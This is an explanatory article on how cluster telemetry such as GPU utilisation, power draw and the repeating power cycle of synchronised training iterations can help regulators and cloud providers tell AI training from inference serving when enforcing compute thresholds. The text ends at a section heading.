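# Telling AI Training from Inference Serving by Utilisation, Network Traffic and Checkpoint Writes

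## How training and serving use a cluster, and why the difference matters

AI data centres do two main kinds of work, training and inference serving. Training uses data to repeatedly update the weights of a new or existing model, which are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference serving uses a finished model to answer requests without changing its weights. Both run on the same accelerators, which are graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips for fast matrix arithmetic, and both can keep thousands of them busy for weeks. A cloud provider or a visiting inspector can therefore see that a cluster is busy without knowing whether it is being used to train a model.

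Cloud providers design their services so that they normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). Reading the code would settle whether a workload is training or inference, but without it they have only telemetry, which means measurements of how hardware behaves, such as power, utilisation or traffic volume, that leave out the data itself. A signature is a pattern in telemetry that one kind of workload tends to produce. The operator is whoever runs the workload, and the verifier is whoever tries to establish from outside what the hardware is doing.

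### What law and policy ask for

Lawmakers identify the most powerful models mainly by the amount of arithmetic used to train them, counted in single operations such as one multiplication or one addition. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, traces this to a period when capability came from training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds practical reasons: large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted, unlike ideas or data.

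US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, counts three US states and the European Union with statutes on the most capable general-purpose models. The state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, use the same threshold as the order. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise.

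Congress has not replaced the federal order. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three serious frontier AI bills had been proposed but not passed as of 4 December 2026. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, used the 10^26 threshold when it was introduced in July (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Another, the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal body limit the inputs to frontier development. Compute is the obvious input to limit, but a limit on development compute would have little effect unless someone can distinguish development from serving.

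Under the European rules, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP or the provider expects it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The duty can therefore begin during the training run. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that the provider may estimate the total from the model's architecture or from GPU usage, as long as the error stays within 30%. An estimate from GPU usage depends on correctly identifying which GPU hours went to training. The provider knows which hours those were, but an outsider has to rely on what the provider reports.

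For now, governments generally take the developer's word. Ansari reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches in April 2026 and found that all of them relied on self-reported compute, with no independent technical means of checking it. California's SB 53 (2025), as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

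Proposals for international agreements depend even more on the distinction between training and inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trace the idea to Shavit (2023), who proposed monitoring compute to verify compliance with rules on large-scale training. Baker and colleagues (2025) described six layers of verification for such agreements, including monitoring built into the hardware. Scher and colleagues (2025) proposed a treaty that would restrict or prohibit training above set thresholds and leave inference alone. Such a treaty cannot be enforced if nobody can tell the two apart. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

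Heim and colleagues put cloud providers at the centre of enforcement. Their model is the bank that keeps records and reports suspicious transfers. Providers already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and this gives an upper limit on what the customer can have trained:

operations available = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × time × share of peak actually reached

Few customers come near the threshold, so a provider can rule out nearly all of them on size alone. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. With Nvidia's rated peak for 16-bit arithmetic, the same calculation gives closer to 40,000. For the few customers who remain, the bill doesn't show how the chips were used. The same chips over the same 90 days could have carried out one very large training run or a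 dozen small ones, or served a popular chatbot. Heim and colleagues use the term "workload classification" for telling these uses apart.

The legal meaning of training does not quite match the physical one. The EU's count of training compute includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, and SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data is physically inference, because the model runs with fixed weights and its output is stored. Even a perfect detector of weight updates would therefore undercount the EU's total. Maldonado criticises the thresholds themselves on related grounds, because newer reasoning models use much of their compute to answer queries rather than to train.

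### One training iteration

A training run repeats one cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times. For a large language model, an iteration typically lasts from several seconds to tens of seconds and goes as follows.

The chips first load a batch of text, often millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, they run the batch through the model's layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The model predicts the next token at every position, and a single number, the loss, measures how wrong the predictions were. The chips keep every layer's intermediate results in memory because the next step uses them.

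The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of each weight's effect on the loss. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. If a layer computes Y = XW from its input X and weights W, the forward pass needs one matrix multiplication. The backward pass needs two of the same size, one for the gradient of the weights (Xᵀ times the gradient of Y) and one for the gradient of the input (the gradient of Y times Wᵀ), which it passes to the layer below. Rahman and Tajdari treat this ratio as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide training, since the extra operations use energy whatever the software looks like.

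It also yields the usual formula for training compute. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. A model with N weights and D tokens of training text thus needs roughly 6 × N × D operations. One trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens come to about 10^26. (For models that use only some of their weights on each token, N counts the weights in use.)

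Each group of chips has computed gradients only for its own share of the batch. The groups then combine their results in the gradient exchange, so that they all hold the same total. Much of this exchange overlaps with the backward pass. The last step before the next iteration is the optimiser update, in which the chips change every weight slightly according to its gradient. Common optimisers also keep one or two running averages per weight, so this step moves a lot of data through memory but does little arithmetic.

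The operator also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which an interrupted run can resume. A checkpoint is usually several times as large as the finished model because it includes the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights.

### One served request

A request arrives from outside the cluster, and a scheduler assigns it to one of many copies of the model, where it shares the chips with other users' requests. The work has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chips run a forward pass over the whole prompt at once. Like the forward pass in training, this involves large matrix multiplications that keep the arithmetic units full. The chips cache intermediate results for each token of the prompt to avoid recomputing them.

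In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token takes a separate forward pass, for which the chips must read the weights from memory again. With 16-bit weights and a single user, the chips do about one operation per byte read. An H100 can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so its arithmetic units would be almost idle. Operators avoid this by decoding for many users together, so that the chips do more work each time they read the weights. The finished tokens go back over the external network, and the server frees the cache.

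Training and serving both run the forward pass. Only training also runs a backward pass, exchanges gradients, applies optimiser updates and writes checkpoints. Serving doesn't change the weights, so it has no progress to save. The most direct test would be to watch whether the weights change in memory, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists as a possible method, of medium feasibility and up to three years away. The same work dismisses a more convenient test, the numerical precision of the arithmetic. Developers have used 8-bit formats to train large models as well as to serve them, although people sometimes assume that training needs higher precision.

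Batch inference has features of both training and serving. An operator runs a finished model over a large stored set of inputs, perhaps to label a billion documents, with no user waiting. The job has no backward pass and doesn't update the model. Its load doesn't follow the daily rhythm of user demand, it exchanges hardly any traffic with the internet, and the chips can run at full load for days. Any large job without users has several of the features that people associate with training.

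### Splitting a model over many chips

Frontier models are too large for one chip, and training one on a single chip would take longer than a lifetime. Engineers split the work across many chips in four ways, which they usually combine.

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different slice of the batch. The groups then exchange gradients, so that every copy makes the same update.
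- Tensor parallelism cuts the individual weight matrices into pieces and puts the pieces on different chips. The chips have to combine partial results inside every layer, so engineers keep them close together on very fast links.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a consecutive block of layers. Each group passes its output on to the next.
- Expert parallelism is for models in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, known as experts. The experts sit on different chips, and the system sends every token to the right ones and back.

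Most of these exchanges are collective communication, in which a whole group of chips takes part. In an all-reduce, the group sums values that its members hold and gives every member the result. In an all-gather, each chip ends up with a copy of what all the others hold, and in an all-to-all, each chip sends different data to every other chip. An all-reduce alone doesn't distinguish training from serving. Data parallelism commonly uses one to add up gradients during training, but tensor parallelism uses all-reduces inside every layer, and operators routinely use tensor parallelism to serve large models. Training and serving can also both use expert and pipeline parallelism.

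The number of chips that must work in step is a better guide. Copies of a model that serve different users don't need to exchange data, so a serving fleet of ten thousand chips is typically hundreds of small groups, each working at its own pace. In ordinary large-scale training, the ten thousand chips form one group, and none starts the next iteration until the gradients from the whole group have been combined. Heim and colleagues relied partly on this in 2024 when they predicted that frontier training would use tens of thousands of accelerators, with fairly constant throughput, traffic that follows the forms of parallelism, and little exchange with the internet. Their prediction was a reasoned guess rather than a measurement.

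### Where a verifier can observe

There are four places to take readings, and they differ in who can get at them.

| Place | What it records | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Counters on the chip | Utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, clock speeds, traffic to the host computer | The operator; a cloud provider that controls the host system; an inspector only through one of them, or through tamper-resistant hardware |
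| Network switches | Volume, timing, source and destination of traffic between servers | Whoever runs the network; an inspector with a tap on the cables |
| Storage | Size and timing of reads and writes | Whoever runs the storage system; an inspector with access to its logs |
| Power supply | Current or power of a chip, a server, a rack or a whole site | The site's owner; the electricity company, for the site as a whole; an inspector with a probe |

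Cloud providers already do much of this recording. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that providers often collect power, network and utilisation data to keep their services running well. The chip's own counters are the easiest source to use. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second through Nvidia's standard management software, without measurably slowing the workload. Instruments on the power supply can take readings far more often. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a current probe to record a GPU's activity ten million times a second.

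How far a reading can be trusted depends on the operator. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant, who controls only the software on rented machines, from a hardware owner, who controls everything. A cloud provider can rely on its own counters to monitor a tenant, but an outside regulator can't rely on the counters in an owner's hardware unless something in the chip prevents the owner from switching them off, altering the readings or feeding in invented ones. Ansari doubts that the counters in today's chips are suited to this, because chip makers designed them for debugging and left them accessible through firmware. A probe on the supply cable avoids that problem, but someone has to enter the building to attach it, and the owner still decides what the chip does while the probe records.

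A provider's records are also limited to its own machines. Ansari notes that they don't cover chips that a developer owns or rents elsewhere.

### Two error rates

A method that labels workloads "training" or "not training" can miss real training or wrongly flag other work, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. The detection rate is the share of real training that the method flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of other work that it flags as training.

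The share of a method's flags that are correct depends on how common training is. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 workloads, of which 10 are training, and uses a method with a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. (Rahman and Tajdari measured 98.9% and 3.06% for undisguised workloads on machines with at most eight GPUs.) The method will probably flag all 10 training workloads, along with 3% of the other 990, or about 30, so only about a quarter of its flags will be correct. If 500 of the 1,000 workloads were training, the same method would produce about 495 correct flags and 15 false ones, and 97% of its flags would be correct.

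For this reason, Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high, because each false positive could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. For the same reason, it makes sense to filter customers by size first. Training is far more common among the few customers with tens of thousands of linked chips than among customers at large, so a flag in that group is more likely to be correct.

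Improving one of the two rates worsens the other. Most classifiers produce a probability, and the verifier chooses how high it must be to flag a workload. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to set this threshold low and accept false alarms. They expect a cloud company to set it high because it wants to keep its customers.

Published rates also depend on how much of a recording each decision covers. Many studies classify one window at a time, with each window lasting from seconds to minutes. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a 3% false-alarm rate per window means about 86 false alarms a day from a single cluster that only serves inference.

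## Utilisation, power level and steadiness of load

The easiest thing to measure on a chip is how busy it is. Nvidia's standard management software reports this as GPU utilisation, one of the nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari recorded. It is the percentage of a short sampling period, at most about a second, during which at least one kernel was running on the chip. A kernel is a small program for one step of the computation, such as a matrix multiplication. A kernel running on just one of an H100's 132 multiprocessors, the blocks that do the computing, raises the figure as much as a kernel that fills them all. Chips usually use kernels to exchange data too, so a chip in a training group can show 100% utilisation while it waits for the slowest member.

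### What GPU utilisation leaves out

Four other measures give a better idea of the work, and people sometimes call them utilisation as well.

- Arithmetic activity is the share of time in which the chip's arithmetic units are working. Nvidia's data-centre monitoring software has separate counters for the multiprocessors as a whole and for the tensor cores, the units inside them that multiply matrices.
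- Memory-bandwidth use is the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory, as a share of the maximum rate.
- Memory occupied is the amount of memory that programs have reserved. A program keeps its memory while it waits, and serving software often reserves nearly all of it in advance, so a full memory is no sign of activity.
- Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) compares the arithmetic that the model needs for the tokens it processes with what the chips could have done at peak speed. For training:

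MFU = 6 × weights × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of one chip)

Chips often do more arithmetic than the model needs. To save memory, developers discard some intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again for the backward pass. Hardware FLOP utilisation counts this repeated work, whereas MFU excludes it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a training run that theoretically needs 10^25 operations but uses 1.5 × 10^25 in practice. An outsider can measure hardware FLOP utilisation more easily than MFU, because MFU requires a count of tokens.

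GPU utilisation can be high even when a chip is doing a small fraction of the arithmetic it is capable of. Suppose an H100 serves a model with 8 billion weights, which take up 16 GB in 16-bit format. The chip can read 3.35 TB from its memory each second, so it needs about 4.8 milliseconds to read all the weights once. Each pass through the weights produces one token for every user in the batch, so 32 users get about 6,700 tokens a second in total. At two operations per weight per token, the chip does 107 trillion operations a second, or 11% of its peak of 989 trillion. This estimate ignores the cached data for each user, which the chip also has to read. GPU utilisation is still close to 100%, because one kernel follows another with hardly a gap.

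Another H100, in a group training the same model, reaches 40% of peak speed, or 396 trillion operations a second. At six operations per weight per token, it processes about 8,200 tokens a second. Its GPU utilisation is also close to 100%.

| Measure | H100 decoding for 32 users | H100 in a training group |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |
| Share of peak arithmetic | 11% | 40% |
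| Memory-bandwidth use | Close to the limit | Well below the limit |
| Memory occupied | Most of it | Most of it |
| Tokens per second | 6,700 | 8,200 |

The share of peak arithmetic differs between these two chips, but it wouldn't separate training from serving in general. The serving chip could raise its share by decoding for more users at once, and it also spends part of its time on prefill, which loads the arithmetic units much as training does. Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Minos*, recorded a Llama model of the same size on an AMD chip, and prefill took about one second of each 3.2-second round of inference. Prompts have also been getting longer. Ye, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *AGFT*, found in request records from Microsoft's Azure cloud that requests with mostly input and little output rose from 46% of the total in 2023 to 92% in 2024. Over one week in May 2024, the average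 request had between 1,200 and 2,100 tokens of input in most hours, and 100 to 200 tokens of output.

### Power level

A verifier who can't read the arithmetic counters may measure power draw instead, since arithmetic uses energy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists power draw as a possible proxy for utilisation but leaves open how closely it tracks utilisation.

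In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured one reason why a GPU's power draw can stay elevated when its utilisation is low. They recorded 756 GPUs in a university cluster once a second for 31 days. They call a GPU execution-idle when, for at least five seconds, a job holds it and keeps a program loaded, but compute and memory activity stay below 5% and the chip exchanges almost no data. In one job, an L40S GPU drew around 110 watts in this state, compared with 35 watts after the program ended. The GPU kept its clock speed high in case work resumed, and in a controlled test its power was still elevated after 2,048 seconds.

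Average utilisation doesn't determine power draw. In a serving test with eight GPUs, Lei and colleagues concentrated the requests on fewer of them and lowered the clock speeds of the rest. Energy use fell to 56% of its previous level, although average utilisation across the eight hardly changed.

Power draw during decode also depends on the type of model. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) measured mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, and found that they leave the chip below its power ceiling. A dense model of comparable size, which uses all its weights on every token, came close to the ceiling.

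The best-known comparison of whole clusters, Microsoft's *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023), found that production training clusters peaked at 97% of the power available to them and interactive serving clusters at 79%. Individual servers in the serving clusters also reached their limits, but at different times. Training chips work in step and peak together, while the bursts of power use from different users' prompts tend to average out.

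Newer measurements don't show the same gap. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded the power draw of servers at a US national laboratory ten times a second. Each server had four H100s and a rated power of 3.52 kW. A server running Llama-3 70B levelled off at around 2.8 kW, whether it was working through several hundred stored prompts or answering a steady stream of about 25 prompts a second. Sixteen servers training an image generator together peaked at about 48 kW, or 3 kW each.

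Vercellino and colleagues then used their recordings to simulate two data centres for a year. The one running training and fine-tuning jobs never drew more than about 73% of its rated power, while the one serving requests reached 80%. Microsoft had found the opposite order, with training higher. The simulated training jobs were modest benchmarks, one of which kept moving data between the GPUs and the host computer. A frontier developer would tune its run to keep the chips busier, so Microsoft's 97% is probably the better guide to large runs. Still, a verifier can't assume that the cluster drawing more power is the one doing the training.

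A single figure also doesn't show how the power varies. Jain and colleagues found that a language model repeatedly exceeded the chip's rated power while answering, whereas a materials-science program left the chip nearly idle between rare, large bursts. They conclude that no single number, whether median, average or peak, is enough to characterise a workload.

### Is training steady and serving bursty?

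Over some periods, measurements match the common expectation that training runs steadily and serving comes in bursts, but over others they contradict it. Heim and colleagues predicted fairly constant throughput for frontier training, while serving load depends on when users send requests.

Over a few seconds, training draws power less steadily than serving. In Microsoft's clusters, the largest rise within two seconds was 37.5% of the available power during training and 9% during serving. Training power falls each time the chips stop computing to exchange data, which happens about once a second in the runs modelled in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). On a single server with eight GPUs, Patel and colleagues saw it fall to 75% of the chips' rated power for one model, 50% for another and 20%, the idle level, for a third. *Lit Silicon* (2025), a study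 of uneven heating among GPUs, also describes training as using nearly all the power provided for it, but with wide swings.

The power draw of Vercellino and colleagues' sixteen servers alternated between about 12 and 48 kW. Much of this variation occurred during evaluation, when the job paused training to generate test images with the unfinished model. Generating images is inference, so a training run can include periods of inference.

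Serving can look just as uneven on a server that handles one request at a time. Patel and colleagues recorded a jump in power at the start of every request, often past the GPU's rated level, while the model processed the prompt. The jump generally lasted less than a second, then power settled at a lower, stable level for decode.

Current serving software blurs this pattern. With continuous batching, the server admits a new request as soon as another finishes, so it processes some users' prompts while it decodes for others. Ye and colleagues compared this with the older method of processing requests in fixed groups, using the same model and request rate. With fixed groups, prefill drew roughly 280 to 325 watts and decode held steady at about 300, so they could tell the two phases apart. With continuous batching, power fluctuated between 270 and 325 watts throughout, and they could not distinguish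 the phases.

The usual expectation is more accurate over periods of minutes. In the university cluster, serving jobs were execution-idle for 61% of their running time, because they kept a model loaded while they waited for requests, compared with 13% for training and 12% for batch inference. This measure can therefore distinguish training from lightly used services, but not from batch inference.

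The 61% may not apply to busy commercial services, because a university's models have fewer users than a popular chatbot. Lei and colleagues also sorted the jobs by keywords in the job records, which is a rough method. To check the figure, they replayed request records from commercial services on their own GPUs. The idle share ranged from 76% for a coding service on Azure to 14% for Alibaba's Qwen chatbot. These figures include pauses shorter than five seconds, which the cluster figures leave out, so the Qwen service was about as steady as the university's training jobs, or steadier.

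Training jobs also have idle gaps. Across the cluster, 48% of idle periods followed heavy traffic between a GPU and its host computer, which suggests that the GPU was waiting for data. At least one in ten of the long-running jobs was not a serving job but was still idle more than a fifth of the time.

Large runs also slow down and stop. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements in which overheating GPUs or congested network links cut a run's throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. If a chip fails, the run usually has to resume from a checkpoint. Vercellino and colleagues' fine-tuning jobs took about three minutes to load the model, prepare the data and reach their working power, and a restart would repeat much of that. Because the chips stop and start together, the data centre's power can change sharply. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, it at times jumped by tens of megawatts,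 according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

Serving load varies over the day with user demand. Microsoft's serving clusters had a daily cycle, and in the simulated serving centre, which used Azure's request pattern, the load rose after 9 am and fell after 10 pm. The simulated training centre also had a daily cycle, but it ran thousands of small jobs a day, and researchers submit more jobs at some hours than at others. A single training run that lasts for months doesn't depend on working hours, so a deep trough in load every night would be some evidence against such a run.

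The absence of a trough is weaker evidence, because the daily cycle fades as a data centre fills up. With 80% of servers occupied on average, peak power was 1.24 times the average in the simulated training centre and 1.21 times in the serving centre. When chips are scarce and demand exceeds supply, serving runs at full capacity day and night.

### The energy argument

Load patterns depend on demand and scheduling, and the operator has some control over both. Rahman and Tajdari put more weight on energy.

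1. Because of the backward pass, training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference with the same model.
2. Arithmetic takes energy, so for the same number of tokens, training uses about three times as much energy.
3. An operator who leaves out the backward pass or the weight update is no longer training.
4. An operator who wants to hide training can therefore shift its energy use around or train less, but can't bring the energy per token down to that of inference.

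The first and third steps hold for ordinary training, but the ratio is lower for some kinds of fine-tuning. In LoRA, for example, the developer freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The chips can then skip computing the gradients of the frozen weights, and the ratio falls from three to about two.

The second step assumes that an operation takes the same energy in training and inference. That is roughly true of prefill, but in decode much of the energy goes into moving weights out of memory. The training chip in the earlier example did 3.7 times as many operations per second as the decoding chip but processed only 1.2 times as many tokens. If the decoding chip drew two-thirds as much power, a training token would take about 1.2 times the energy of a decoded one, rather than the three times that the assumption implies.

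A bigger problem is that the observer doesn't know how many tokens the cluster has processed. The meter measures only total energy, which is the number of tokens multiplied by the energy per token. If a forward pass on one token takes energy *e*, then training on one trillion tokens takes 3*e* × 1 trillion, which equals the *e* × 3 trillion needed to run the same model over three trillion tokens. Operators also try to keep expensive chips fully loaded whatever the work is, so both clusters draw similar power, and a power meter doesn't show that the training cluster is processing fewer tokens.

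Total energy use over months doesn't reliably distinguish training from serving, because serving a model can use more energy than training it did. Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, in *Power Hungry Processing* (2023), estimated that serving a widely used model would use more energy than its training within weeks or months of release. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) collects estimates from before chatbots were common, in which inference accounted for 35% to 60% of a model's energy use. It also cites a projection that inference will make up 85% of the AI computing load by 2028.

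Rahman and Tajdari do specify that the number of tokens is the same. They add that power was a useful feature in their own classifier and that Microsoft's serving clusters drew less power than its training clusters. Both findings show that power can help distinguish training from serving in practice, but neither measures the threefold ratio. Serving draws less power largely because of gaps between requests and slow memory reads in decode, and a service with more users and longer prompts has less of both.

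The argument would be much stronger with a reliable token count. Providers already count tokens to bill their customers. An inspector could measure how much energy the model uses per token on the same hardware, multiply by the declared number of tokens and compare the result with the metered energy use. Metered use well above this estimate would mean that the chips were also doing something undeclared. However, *Beyond Training* found no vendor that offers energy accounting for individual requests and rates the idea as speculative. The inspector would also need another way to confirm the token count, because it would come from the operator.

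### Ruling training out

Power levels are more useful for ruling out a large training run than for identifying one. A chip at idle power can't be doing much arithmetic, so trustworthy power readings give an upper bound on the share of its peak speed that a cluster reached. Heim and colleagues estimate that 60,000 H100s can carry out 10^26 operations in 90 days. If power readings showed that the chips were idle for half that time, the total would be at most about 5 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold but above the European one.

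A more exact figure is hard to get. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), consider multiplying a chip's measured power by the number of operations it performs per unit of energy. They warn that this efficiency has a complex relationship with power and other properties of the chip. Some of the power goes into memory traffic and leakage, and temperature and wear may also matter. An inspector could get a cautious upper limit by assuming the efficiency of a well-run training job throughout. For the decoding chip in the example, which draws two-thirds of the training chip's power, that limit would be about two and a half times the arithmetic it actually did. The estimate for a large serving fleet could therefore exceed a training threshold even if the fleet had done no training.

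High readings are much less conclusive. Power use that stays high and fairly steady for weeks, when averaged over minutes, could come from a frontier training run, a long batch job or a chatbot with more users than it can handle. The operator can also influence the readings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that defeating a classifier based on utilisation might add around 20% to the cost of training, which a government determined to break an agreement could afford.

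## The repeating training cycle in power draw

Besides high power use, large-scale training normally produces a regular rise and fall in the power draw of the whole building. Each rise and fall is one iteration, and the rate at which iterations repeat is the iteration cadence. A meter on the building's supply cable can record this cadence without access to the chips or their software.

### Why the power rises and falls

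During the forward and backward passes, a training chip draws close to its rated power. Its arithmetic units then have little to do while it waits for the part of the gradient exchange that didn't overlap with the backward pass. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a GPU's power fell almost to its idle level during this wait in a large production job.

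No chip can start the next iteration until the exchange is complete, so the power draw of thousands of chips falls and recovers together. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Meta cluster of 83,000 GPUs, reports that their timing differs only by milliseconds. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that draws 35 MW while it computes and 7 MW while it communicates.

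Serving also has a cycle, but it is much faster. The H100 in the earlier example takes 4.8 milliseconds for each decoding pass, so it makes about 200 passes a second, far too many for an ordinary power meter to follow. The small groups of chips in a serving fleet also don't work in step with one another.

The slower changes in serving power follow user requests. In *From Servers to Sites* (2026), Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal recorded an H100 serving a small Llama model and found that every large change in power coincided with a change in the number of active requests. Power jumped when a prompt arrived and fell when an answer was complete. Users send requests at irregular times, so these changes spread over many frequencies instead of concentrating at one. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) likewise finds that inference doesn't produce the repeated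 swings of training.

### Why scale helps

Suppose the power draw of each of N chips varies by an amount *a*. If the chips vary in step, the total varies by N × *a*. If they vary independently, rises in some chips cancel falls in others. The variances add up to N × *a*², so the total typically varies by the square root of that, √N × *a*.

For chips that draw 700 watts and vary by 200 watts, this gives:

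| Chips | Total power | Variation in step | Variation out of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 W | 200 W (29%) | 200 W (29%) |
| 100 | 70 kW | 20 kW (29%) | 2 kW (2.9%) |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 2 MW (29%) | 20 kW (0.29%) |

With 10,000 chips, the training cycle is a hundred times as large as the fluctuations of a serving fleet, if the individual chips vary equally. The square-root rule assumes that the serving chips vary independently, which isn't quite true because demand rises across the fleet in the morning. But those changes take minutes or hours, so they don't look like a cycle of about a second.

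NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* compares ordinary data-centre work with training in two heat maps, where each row is one GPU. The ordinary work produces a random pattern, while training produces stripes across all the rows.

A single chip is a poor place to look for this cycle. Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU, and each iteration moved its power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts, or roughly 0.4% of the board's power. The card had no other chips to exchange gradients with, so it never had to wait for them. (A much faster probe can still pick up other parts of the iteration on one chip.)

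### The simulated data centre

Companies seldom publish power recordings of frontier training runs, so Kimpson and colleagues tested their detector, published in October 2026, on simulated power draw. They took the training part of the simulation from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which used it to study how AI data centres might affect the electricity grid.

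In Ko and Zhu's model, power alternates between a high phase, when the chips compute, and a low phase, when they communicate. The high phase takes up 55% to 80% of each iteration, and power in the low phase is 30% lower on average. Each run repeats this cycle at its own rate, between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz (cycles per second). Ko and Zhu chose this range because grid monitoring reports had linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. The length of each iteration also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about 10%.

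That random variation averages out over many iterations and leaves the cadence where it was. Real slowdowns, such as those from overheating GPUs, last longer, and changes in temperature over a day shift throughput by a further 1% to 2%. Kimpson and colleagues added a drift factor to represent this:

length of an iteration = 1 ÷ (usual cadence × drift factor × (1 + random variation))

The drift factor starts at 1. In each iteration it changes by a small random amount and moves 2% of the way back towards 1, so a slowdown typically lasts around 50 iterations. The size of the random changes determines how much the cadence varies. A drift of 0.4 Hz means the cadence has a standard deviation of 0.4 Hz around its usual value.

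The simulated facility uses 90% of its AI power for one dominant workload. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the comparison case, inference replaces the dominant training run and the small jobs continue. Because both cases include some training, the detector has to find a large run among small ones.

Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model. It combines a constant base load, random noise between 0.1 and 4 Hz for decode, short pulses for prefill, and a slower variation for the uneven load in mixture-of-experts models. They deliberately made the noise large by treating the whole fleet as one serving system rather than as independent copies, whose noise would partly cancel out by the square-root rule. Across the frequencies the detector searches, the modelled inference power varies more than the modelled training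 power but has no peak at any one frequency.

### How the tracker works

Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a frequency as it changes. It makes one decision for each five-minute window. A simpler detector would compute the spectrum of the whole recording, which gives the strength of the variation at each frequency, and look for a sharp peak. That detector misses a training cycle whose frequency drifts, because the drift smears out the peak.

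1. Cut the recording into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half.
2. Compute the spectrum of each frame. Between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, this gives 23 frequency bins, each 0.0625 Hz wide.
3. Give each bin a contrast, which measures how far it stands out in its own frame:

   contrast = ln(power in the bin ÷ median power of the 23 bins)

4. Choose one bin in each frame, so that the choices form a path through the recording. Add up the contrasts along the path and subtract one point for every bin by which the path moves between frames.
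5. Find the path with the highest total and divide the total by the number of frames:

   score = highest value of (sum of contrasts − number of bins moved) ÷ 36

6. Flag the window as training if the score exceeds a threshold.

There are 23³⁶ possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. It works forward frame by frame and keeps only the best path into each bin.

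Suppose the bin at the training cadence is 7.4 times as strong as the median bin in every frame. Its contrast is ln 7.4, or about 2. If the cadence stays in the same bin, the score is 2. If it moves by one bin 18 times, the score is (72 − 18) ÷ 36 = 1.5, which is still well above the threshold of about 0.91.

Random noise also has a strongest bin in every frame, with a contrast of perhaps 1.6. But that bin is typically seven or eight bins away from the previous frame's strongest bin, so following it loses more points than it gains. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73.

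Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold using 200 recordings without a large training run. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, they chose it so that at most 2 of the recordings exceeded it. With so few recordings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%.

### Detection in five-minute windows

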